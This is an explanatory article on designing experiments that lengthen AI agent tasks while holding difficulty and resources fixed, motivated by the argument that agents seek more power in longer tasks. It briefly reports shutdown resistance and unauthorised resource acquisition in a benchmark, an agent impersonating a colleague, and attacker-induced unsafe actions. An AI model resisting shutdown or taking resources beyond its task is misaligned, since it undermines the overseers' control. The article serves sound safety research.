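# Varying agent task length while holding task content and difficulty fixed

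## What it means to change only the length of a task

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Some tasks take an agent a handful of actions, and others take thousands. Testing whether agents behave differently in long tasks is hard because those tasks are also often more difficult, leave more room for things to go wrong, and use more money and computing time. To learn how length itself affects an agent, an experimenter must lengthen a task without changing anything else.

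Task length is measured in steps, each of which is one action or operation by the agent. Several steps usually make up a stage, a part of the task with its own test of completion. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the experimenter normally resets the environment.

Much of the interest in this question comes from an argument about power. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and holding resources, help with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025) sets out this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, following Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Task length matters because resources take time to gain and more time to use. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the case of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding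 task. Extra computing power might help, but the agent may not have time to get it by hacking. An agent with five years to grow a company would have time. So, other things equal, agents should acquire more resources and do more to protect themselves in longer tasks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and the law. An agent may have similar competing goals.

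In theory, the effect of length can go in either direction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies a related problem, systems that can change what their users want, and finds that a longer horizon can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to influence them. Some kinds of influence reduce reward at first and are worthwhile only if there is time to make up the loss. Clickbait, by contrast, is the best choice for a recommender that looks one step ahead, but a bad one for a recommender that also counts the trust it will lose.

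An agent's planning horizon is also separate from the length of its task. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, so it never gives up anything now for a benefit more than N steps away. Lengthening its task from 2N to 20N steps would give it no new reason to do so. If the longer task didn't change this agent's results, that would be weak evidence about an agent that plans further ahead.

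Experiments also need a behavior to count, which here is the acquisitive action, one that gains resources, access or control beyond what the current step requires. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of 1,680 runs by ten models, looked for a narrower set of behaviors, namely resistance to shutdown and resource acquisition in cases where these shortcuts violated the user's instructions.

### Kinds of length

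Required length is the fewest steps in which a perfect agent could finish the task, so it does not depend on which agent attempts it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the intrinsic horizon. Realised length is the length of the agent's actual attempt, including retries and waiting. Stated length is the deadline, duration or step budget in the agent's instructions, and it may differ from both required and realised length.

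A single change to an experiment can alter more than one aspect of a task's length. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated business, cut its simulation from 500 days to 50 and told agents to maximise their cash over the shorter period. This changed the stated length, the number of days agents could act, and the time available for investments to pay off. No model finished the short version above its starting balance, so a shorter task is not necessarily easy.

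Realised length can also be measured in several units, and a run can be long in one but short in another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), clock time and changes to outside systems, among others. Its example is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, where runs pass 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple.

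People also use "length" to mean human completion time or context length, and both are better treated separately. Human completion time is how long a person would need for the task. Researchers track agents' progress by how long a task can be, in human time, before the agent's success rate drops below some level, such as 50%. This measure combines the number of steps with their difficulty, since a person might spend an hour on sixty trivial entries or on one hard proof. Context length is a property of the model, the number of tokens it can attend to at once. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the software around a model can summarise earlier steps, so a long task can fit in a short context. Experimenters still have to monitor how much context a task uses, because a longer task normally puts more text in front of the model unless something trims it.

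### Why observed run length proves little

Sorting a large number of runs by realised length and checking whether agents acquire more in the long ones would not isolate the effect of task length, because failure can both lengthen a run and lead an agent to acquire more. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a task that needs twenty operations but can turn into eighty through repeated failure. Suppose that an agent asks for wider permissions only after an operation has failed. Its eighty-operation runs will contain many more such requests than its twenty-operation runs, although the task and its required length were the same every time.

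In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report data in which failures lengthen runs. They ran a language model on the same 114 customer-service tasks with 16-bit weights and then with 4-bit weights, four times per task at each precision. At the lower precision, calls to tools that were not on the model's list rose from 649 to 1,646, and the average episode grew from 7.3 tool calls to 9.4. The additional bad calls come to about 2.2 per episode, enough to account for the whole increase. The success rate hardly changed. Someone who saw only the run lengths might have concluded that the tasks in the 4-bit runs were longer.

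Sometimes a run is long because of something the agent did earlier in it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited for 81 turns. Such cases may be common. In the 95 failed runs that they examined, using a language model as annotator, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through.

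When tasks are pooled, differences in difficulty are enough to make failed runs look longer, because hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks and also found that every agent's failed runs were longer, by 14% to 112%. Comparing runs within each task reversed the pattern. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the runs on any one task come from different agents, and the abler agents may simply do more checking.

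Holding both the task and the agent fixed is better, but still not enough to isolate the effect of length. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of a model's error varied between attempts rather than being the same mistake every time. When repeated attempts at each question were split at the median length, the longer ones were substantially more inconsistent, though about as accurate. But assigning the model a larger reasoning budget reduced inconsistency. Only the assigned budget is an intervention. In the median split, an attempt may have run long because the model was already struggling.

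Sorting tasks by the length their designers intended avoids some of these problems but not others. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robotic manipulation, reports at least one safety violation in 12% of runs on its shortest tasks and in 60% on its long ones. But the long tasks are different tasks, and they involve repeated contacts and placements, each of which is another chance to break a rule. The violation rate could therefore be higher on long tasks even if the robot is no more likely to break a rule at any given moment.

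### What has to stay the same

Suppose an agent has to reconcile n invoices. For each invoice, it looks up the matching payment, compares the amounts and records the result, which uses three credits on average. The experimenter gives it a supply of credits at the start, but it can obtain more from another department's pool by filling in a form in the accounting system. Filling in the form is the acquisitive action. The agent does not need the extra credits to do the job, but they would let it check every invoice a second time, which is more valuable when more invoices remain. The experimenter wants to know whether the agent fills in the form more often with 100 invoices than with 10, and whether length is the reason.

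Changing only the length of a task requires holding its difficulty fixed, which could mean the difficulty of each step or of the whole task. If an agent processes invoices from one pile, the hundredth is no harder in itself than the first, but a longer job is harder to complete because small chances of error compound over more steps. For an agent with fixed abilities, step difficulty and whole-task difficulty can't both stay constant as the task gets longer. Keeping the whole task equally hard would require easier invoices in the longer version, which changes the content. When the subtasks are identical, the natural choice is to fix the difficulty of each step and to say so.

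Size is a bad substitute for either measure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 programming tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each needed at most ten changes in a single file and human annotators had rated it as less than an hour's work.

The failure rate also needs to be defined carefully, since it can be a probability per step, per stage or per episode. If the agent mishandles one invoice in fifty, a batch of ten will usually have no failures, while batches of a hundred will average two. If the agent tends to look for a workaround after a failure, and extra credits are one, it will fill in the form more often in the longer batch even though its failure rate per invoice is the same. Reporting only the rate per invoice would hide this, so the experimenter also needs to know how many failures had already happened each time the agent could have drawn on the pool.

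Resource need, meaning the credits, time or tool calls that the task requires, is the hardest of the three to hold fixed, because the total has to grow with the task. Ten invoices need about 30 credits and a hundred need about 300. An agent with 36 credits and a hundred invoices will run short, and if it then takes the pool, that shows only that it recognized the shortage. The supply must therefore rise with the number of invoices. The right increase is not obvious, because it must keep the risk of running out the same, and that risk depends on the slack, meaning the credits beyond the expected need.

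Suppose that the costs of the invoices vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one credit. With ten invoices, a slack of six credits leaves roughly a 3% chance of running out. With a hundred invoices, the same slack leaves about a 27% chance. Scaling the slack in proportion, to 60 credits, almost eliminates the risk and makes the longer task safer than the shorter one. A slack of about 19 credits would give the longer task the same 3% chance of running out as the shorter one.

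*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) shows that when a rational agent has to survive on a limited budget, changing the horizon alone can shift its best policy from risk-seeking to risk-neutral or risk-averse. Such an agent might leave the pool alone at one value of n and take it at another, even if it has no general disposition to accumulate credits.

An experimenter can make the invoice job longer in four ways. The first is to chain identical subtasks, so that the agent handles a hundred invoices from the same pile instead of ten. The second is to add follow-on stages, so that after the original ten invoices the agent also writes to suppliers about the mismatches and draws up a payment schedule, with a separate test for each added stage. The third is to state a longer deadline or a larger budget in the instructions, say ten days instead of one, without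 changing the work. The fourth is to repeat episodes, giving the agent one batch of ten after another and resetting the accounts between batches. In this case, the experimenter must also choose whether unspent credits carry over.

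## What arithmetic alone predicts when a task gets longer

An agent that behaves the same way at every step will still finish a smaller share of long tasks than short ones, and it will break a rule in a larger share of its long runs. It may also have more to gain from extra resources, and its risk of running out will change. An experimenter needs to know how large these effects should be before attributing a difference between short and long tasks to a change in the agent's behavior.

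### Whole-task success

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of how the others went, and one mistake fails the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to s:

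n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Success drops below one half at 7 steps when step accuracy is 90%, at 69 steps when it is 99%, and at 693 steps when it is 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and stress how steeply this length rises once accuracy is high.

To complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, an agent needs a step accuracy of about 99.9%. Its error rate per step must be about a tenth that of an agent that completes 90% of ten-step tasks. So an experimenter who simplifies the long version of a task until its success rate matches the short version's has cut the error rate per step to about a tenth.

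The formula is only a baseline. If the steps differ in difficulty, the product of their separate accuracies replaces p^n. Sinha and colleagues also find that step accuracy falls as a run goes on. Repairing errors, by contrast, makes long runs more likely to succeed. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this using a model with invented numbers, in which a clean run picks up an error with probability 3% at each step, and a run containing an error fails permanently with probability 5% at each step. If the agent never repairs its errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and only half of those are clean. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% survive, most of them clean. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore perform almost identically on short tasks and very differently on long ones.

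### Constant hazard

Many tasks don't divide neatly into steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing, given no failure so far, is the same for each minute a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

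This account assumes that a task consists of many subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and that failing any one of them fails the task. The subtasks can differ in length, since only their total duration matters. The account roughly fits the data, which Ord took as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)) of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a ratio of only a quarter to a sixth. Success therefore falls sooner than a constant hazard predicts, and then more slowly. Ord dropped the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates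 for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A reanalysis had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The fitted value for agents was around 0.6.

But the hazard measured across many tasks can fall even when it is constant within each one. Suppose that half the tasks of every length carry a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. The agent will complete 63% of ten-step tasks, 47% of twenty-step tasks and 39% of thirty-step tasks. A single constant rate that gave 63% at ten steps would give 39% at twenty and 25% at thirty. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes along because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the later successes come mostly from easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility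 in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves METR fits can never rule out a rising hazard within tasks, and that they can't rule out a constant one when they have this flattened shape.

Running each task twice helps show whether the hazard falls during a task. Under a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to complete a ten-step task twice as to complete an equally demanding twenty-step task once, because both require twenty steps without a failure. In the example, both ten-step runs succeed on 47% of tasks, the same as the success rate at twenty steps. If the hazard fell during each task, the agent would complete both short runs less often than the single long run, because it would go through the risky early steps twice.

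Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, results for the five models with the longest time horizons suggested that the hazard rises over at least part of a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task continued for twice as long. METR's long and short tasks are different tasks, so an apparent rise in hazard could mean that the long ones are harder per minute. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires running the same task at several lengths.

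### Misconduct per step and per episode

The same formula applies to rule-breaking. If an agent breaks a rule with probability q at each step, the chance of at least one violation in an n-step episode is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.1%, this is 1% for a ten-step episode and 18% for a two-hundred-step episode, although the agent's disposition is the same in both.

Small experiments can exaggerate the contrast further. A hundred ten-step episodes contain 1,000 steps, so the experimenter should expect one violation and has a 37% chance of seeing none. A hundred episodes of two hundred steps should produce about twenty. An experimenter who saw no violations in the short episodes could wrongly conclude that the agent misbehaves only in long tasks. Running 2,000 short episodes would give both conditions 20,000 steps and a fair chance of showing the same rate. Even 20,000 steps are too few for rarer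 behavior. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as a possible probability of an unsafe output from a well-trained model. At that rate per step, 20,000 steps would have only a 2% chance of including a violation.

An event can become more common per episode even when its rate per step falls. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 scenarios in which an automated attacker tries to draw an agent into unsafe actions, once with a four-turn limit and once with a ten-turn limit. Across 14 of its 16 risk categories, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. A constant rate per turn that produced 30.9% in four turns would have produced about 60% in ten, so the extra turns added much less risk than the first four. Some episodes may have ended before the limit, and the most vulnerable scenarios had probably already gone wrong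 by the fourth turn, so this result doesn't show that agents grew more careful.

If disposition does change during a run, the arithmetic is different. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent whose earlier training wears off with each exposure to a new environment, so its chance of a violation at each exposure grows roughly in proportion to the number of exposures so far. The chance of a clean record after n exposures then falls like e^(−n²/2N), where N sets how slowly the training wears off. If this agent and a constant-rate agent both have a 1% chance of a violation within ten steps, then within two hundred steps the constant-rate agent has an 18% chance and the changing agent about 98%. Doubling the task length is a quicker check. If 90% of runs are clean at one length, 81% should be clean at twice that length under a constant rate, and 66% under the wearing-off model.

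Both predictions assume that violations are not bunched together. If violations average 0.2 per episode, 18% of episodes contain at least one when violations are independent, but only about 5% do when they come in bursts of four. Trained agents also show this kind of difference. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compared agents that earned similar rewards under different training methods. In one comparison, an agent trained to keep violations low in each episode committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for an agent trained to keep the average low.

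For these reasons, neither rate is enough on its own. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting at which steps violations occur, how many episodes contain one, and, where possible, how many steps pass before the first. For acquisitive actions, the best denominator is often the number of opportunities rather than steps. An agent that can request extra credits only at the end of each batch has ten chances in a ten-batch job, however many steps each batch takes.

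### When extra resources pay for themselves

Task length can also give an agent a good reason to behave differently. Suppose an agent can pay 30 credits at the start of a job for access to a pool of computing time, which then saves it 1 credit on every step it attempts. Buying access is worthwhile only if the agent attempts more than 30 steps. The agent would lose 20 credits by buying access for a ten-step job and gain 70 for a hundred-step job, provided it attempts all hundred steps.

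A longer job makes the same purchase worth more, even though each step is as hard as before and the agent has enough credits in either case. Experimenters studying task length should look for this effect and distinguish it from purchases prompted by failures or shortages.

The timing of a purchase helps show why the agent bought the pool. The pool's value depends on how many steps remain, so a reliable agent gains from buying at the start of a hundred-step job but not with twenty steps to go. An agent responding to this incentive should buy early or not at all. Purchases that follow an error or a falling balance suggest another cause. A longer job also gives the agent more chances to buy, so an agent that buys at random with a small probability per step will buy more often. Offering the pool only once, at the start of both the short and long versions, removes this problem.

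The agent's reliability matters as well, because an agent can use the pool only on steps that it reaches. If a failure ends the run, the agent always attempts the first step, attempts the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of attempts:

(1 − p^n) / (1 − p)

For a hundred-step job, an agent makes about 63 attempts on average at 99% step accuracy and 20 at 95%. However long the job, this average can't exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the step accuracy. For the less reliable agent the limit is 20, below the average of 30 it would need, so it should decline the pool at every length.

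| Step accuracy | Expected attempts in a 100-step job | Shortest job in which the pool pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 31 steps |
| 99.9% | 95 | 31 steps |
| 99% | 63 | 36 steps |
| 97% | 32 | 76 steps |
| 95% | 20 | never |

An experiment comparing 10 steps with 50 would therefore give the 99% agent a reason to change its behavior, but not the 97% agent. If only the 99% agent bought access in the longer task, this would not show that it had a stronger tendency to accumulate resources.

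The result depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If the run ends at the first failure, an agent with 95% accuracy per step makes about 20 attempts on average in a hundred-step job. In practice, failure often doesn't end a run early, as the long failed runs in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* show. If the agent can retry a failed step until it succeeds, it needs n/p attempts on average, or about 105 for the same job. The less reliable agent then has slightly more to gain from the pool than a perfect one. If it has to restart the whole job after each failure, the expected number of attempts is (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p), or about 3,360. The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* builds on Ord's half-life model and argues that the monetary cost of each successful outcome also grows exponentially with task length. An experimenter has to choose one rule for failures and apply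 it at every length.

An agent also acts on its own estimate of the remaining work, which may be wrong. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would need for programming tasks. All eight tended to underestimate, and the highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39. An agent that underestimates the remaining work may turn down a pool that would have been worth acquiring. If agents acquire no more in long tasks than in short ones, poor forecasting is one possible explanation.

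### Why no budget keeps scarcity the same

In the invoice example, the longer job was safer because spare credits grew in proportion to the work. Other rules cause different problems. Suppose that each step costs 1 credit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the costs are independent. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it is 1.6 credits at ten steps and 5 at a hundred.

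The table compares four rules. Each supplies 11 credits for ten steps, 10% more than the expected need. The chances come from the normal approximation.

| Rule for the supply | Credits for 100 steps | Chance of running short, 10 steps | Chance of running short, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total | 11 | 26% | almost certain |
| Same number of spare credits | 101 | 26% | 42% |
| Same percentage to spare | 110 | 26% | 2% |
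| Spare credits grow with the square root of n | 103.2 | 26% | 26% |

The last rule holds the chance of running short fixed, but the spare credits drop from 10% of the expected need to about 3%, and the average shortfall when the agent does run short rises from about 1 credit in the short job to 3 in the long one. The longer job could seem equally tight, tighter or looser, depending on whether the agent attends to its chance of running out, its percentage margin or the credits it might lack. No rule can hold all three constant, so the experimenter has to decide which matters most and report the others.

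The calculation also assumes that the costs of different steps are independent, which may not be true. If an agent begins with a wasteful approach, every step may cost more than it needs to. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same agent on the same problem could differ by up to 30 times in tokens, and that the runs that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a language model 2,700 times on five programming tasks, varying the instructions and the amount of reasoning. The spread in cost between repeated runs grew almost in proportion to their average cost, whereas it would have grown with the square root of that average if the steps had been independent and had a fixed average cost.

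If the same pattern held when a task got longer, the standard deviation at a hundred steps would be about 16 credits instead of 5. The 10% margin would then leave a 26% chance of running short at both lengths, while a margin set by the square-root rule would raise that chance to 42% in the longer job. Smékal compared different tasks and settings rather than longer and shorter versions of one task, so these results don't establish which rule is right. They are a reason to measure the spread in pilot runs at each length before setting the supply.

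When the budget is in tokens, the average number of tokens used per step may change too. Many agents resend the entire history to the model every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model reads about 27,500 tokens over ten turns and 2.5 million over a hundred, 92 times as many for ten times the turns. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates that at a hundred turns this uses about six times as many tokens as holding the history to 4,000 tokens. *Green SARC* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for an agent that resends everything, but in records of 8,902 real conversations the total grew more slowly. A token budget that rises in proportion to the number of steps could therefore be tight for one agent and generous for another.

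Counting the budget in steps avoids much of this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes one kind of budget that counts every model turn as exactly one unit, whatever the agent writes. The amount used per step then doesn't vary, but the total still does because some steps need retries. At 95% step accuracy, an agent with 10% more attempts than it expects to need will run out about 10% of the time in a ten-step job and less than 0.1% of the time in a hundred-step job.

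The experimenter can refill the agent's balance before every step instead of supplying a fixed total at the start. With a fixed total, the agent in the longer job starts with a much larger balance, which falls over a longer period. With refills, the agent sees the same balance before each step at either length, and each step has the same risk of costing more than the agent has. The risk per episode still grows with length. If step costs follow a normal distribution and the balance returns to 2.5 credits each time, the agent runs short on about 0.13% of steps, or about 1.3% of ten-step episodes and 13% of hundred-step episodes.

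Refilling can also remove the incentive the experiment is meant to study. If the balance returns to 2.5 credits whatever the agent spends, the agent gains nothing by saving a credit on each step, so paying 30 credits for a pool is never worthwhile, however long the job. The experimenter can restore the incentive by charging each step to the refilled balance and letting the agent keep what it saves in a separate account that counts towards its final score. The pool would then be worth more in a longer job, while the risk of running out at each step would stay the same.

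## Chaining identical subtasks

The most direct way to lengthen a task is to give the agent more of the same work. Sinha and colleagues did this with steps so easy that most of the models they tested almost never got the first one wrong. They then measured how the models did on many such steps in a row.

### The running-sum test

The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. It keeps a running total, which starts at zero. In each turn, the experimenter supplies one or more of the words, and the model must look up their values, add them to the total and reply with the new total.

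In most real tasks, an agent also needs background knowledge and has to plan its next steps, and a longer task may require more of both. Here the model gets the knowledge from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the steps. If it does worse in a longer chain, harder planning can't be the reason.

The example in Sinha and colleagues' prompt uses a dictionary of six words: apple is 5, banana 0, cherry 7, grape −4, kiwi 2 and mango −1. With two words per turn, the task takes three turns.

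| Turn | Words supplied | Calculation | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, banana | 0 + 5 + 0 | 5 |
| 2 | cherry, grape | 5 + 7 − 4 | 8 |
| 3 | kiwi, mango | 8 + 2 − 1 | 9 |

The same six steps also fit into two turns of three words or one turn of six. The number of steps equals the number of turns times the words per turn, and the experimenter can change either factor separately.

Suppose the model replies 18 instead of 8 in the second turn and then 19 in the third. The third total is wrong, but the model correctly updated its previous total. Marking each total right or wrong would make every step after the first mistake look like a new failure. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two measures. Turn accuracy is the share of updates that are correct, given whatever total the model had before. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

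They tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but turn accuracy declined over the run. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall that far.

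The first turn is also easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to give the value of the first word. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of a step separately, and models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. Accuracy declined slowly when models received each number directly and only had to add it to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. The difficulty seems to come from keeping a total up to date while doing something else.

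*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar gap with a different repeated operation, inserting items into data structures. Performance dropped much more sharply on chains of insertions than on single ones. Training on single insertions helped only marginally with the chains.

The two ways of lengthening the running sum can produce different results even when the total number of steps is the same. When Sinha and colleagues fixed that total and varied how many steps went into each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn and badly in between. A language model could also, in theory, add a list of numbers in parallel, so a turn with a hundred words doesn't necessarily require a hundred successive operations. Supplying the words in separate turns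 forces the model to take them in order.

### Scores from 2025 and later tests

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

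A harder chain suggests that even a fairly small model can now keep exact track of a long calculation. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. This took 196 tool calls in 64 rounds. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next without error. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct.

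If errors were independent, that success rate would imply about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 runs on the same service never produced an answer. Some were aborted development runs, so not all are model failures. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy per call to 99.2%, more than tripling the per-call error rate. An experimenter comparing chain lengths needs a fixed rule for unfinished runs, since longer chains give a model more chances to stop early.

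A model can also lose its place in repetitive work. In seven of the long runs, gpt-oss-120b jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs succeeded. Their realised length was shorter than the required length because the model skipped part of the task.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Turn accuracy in the running sum might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own in the same format. They set the fraction of wrong replies and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history had the same number of turns in every condition, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

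With a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. One possible explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text with a series of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

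Larger models showed the same effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so long context alone did them little harm. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in that history rose. Identical steps therefore do not guarantee a constant failure rate per step. An early error can raise the rate for the rest of the run, and a longer chain has more steps for it to affect.

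Self-conditioning makes new mistakes more likely, which is different from carrying a wrong value forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a ledger task in which it numbered each record as it went. Partway through, Serval changed one number in the model's history so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later number was wrong but correctly continued from the one before, so measured by turn accuracy the model would have made no further mistakes.

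Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the running-sum results, since an agent may keep repeating a failed action only because it can't find a better one.

### What thinking changes

Thinking models are trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the injected-error experiment with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

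Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking may protect models from their earlier errors. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right answer instead of continuing the existing pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers. A model that ignores its previous total presumably has to add up all the words' values again, which means one hundred values at turn 100. This would make later steps longer.

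The protection does not extend to every kind of error. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it themselves. On ten hard competition problems, Qwen3-32B was right 65% of the time without an incorrect solution, 41% with one and 30% with two. GPT-5 barely changed, scoring 89%, 88% and 86%. These incorrect solutions were full attempts at the same problem, whereas a wrong total in the running sum contains no reasoning for the model to copy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that when seven open-weight models chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, it matched an error already in their context more than 75% of the time. Some of those matches are due to chance, since each question has only a few wrong options.

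Removing old reasoning can also hurt performance. In the MD5 task, Pai and Xian found that success collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was missing from its context. Moving the same text into the visible replies did not help. Experimenters therefore need to choose a rule for handling old reasoning and apply it at every length. If the software deletes old reasoning only once the context is full, only the long runs will be affected.

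### How identical steps become harder

The running sum repeats the same instruction at every turn, but each word moves the total up or down by as much as 99, so after a hundred turns it will typically be several hundred away from zero. The model then has to add a two-digit number to a three-digit one, which may be harder than the early additions. In the injected-error experiment, the drop between turn 1 and turn 100 with a correct history could therefore reflect larger numbers as well as a longer context. Choosing words that keep the total within a fixed range would avoid this problem.

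Serval's ledger task shows the same problem more clearly because it scores each part of a step separately. For each of 400 records, the model had to write the record's number, copy a code, add two integers and report whether the code had appeared before. The model made no errors in numbering the records in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data could not rule out a rise. But the chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

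The late steps contained harder cases. A code can reappear after a gap of 300 steps only after step 300, and the model often missed repeats after long gaps. When the gap was only 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The model also wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate more often, once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. By then it had seen many more codes it could confuse with the new one.

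The invoice job would have the same problem if the agent had to check whether each invoice had already been paid. It would have to compare the tenth invoice with nine others and the hundredth with 99, so each subtask would be a little harder than the last, even though the instructions would make them look identical. Checking each invoice only against its own payment record avoids this.

Growing context is harder to avoid. One option is to add irrelevant text to the short runs until their contexts are as long as those of the long runs, but this can change more than context length. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model's counting failed in all 20 runs, even though the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. Copying and adding showed no clear change, so the extra text may have interfered only with counting.

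### Repeated work in a shared environment

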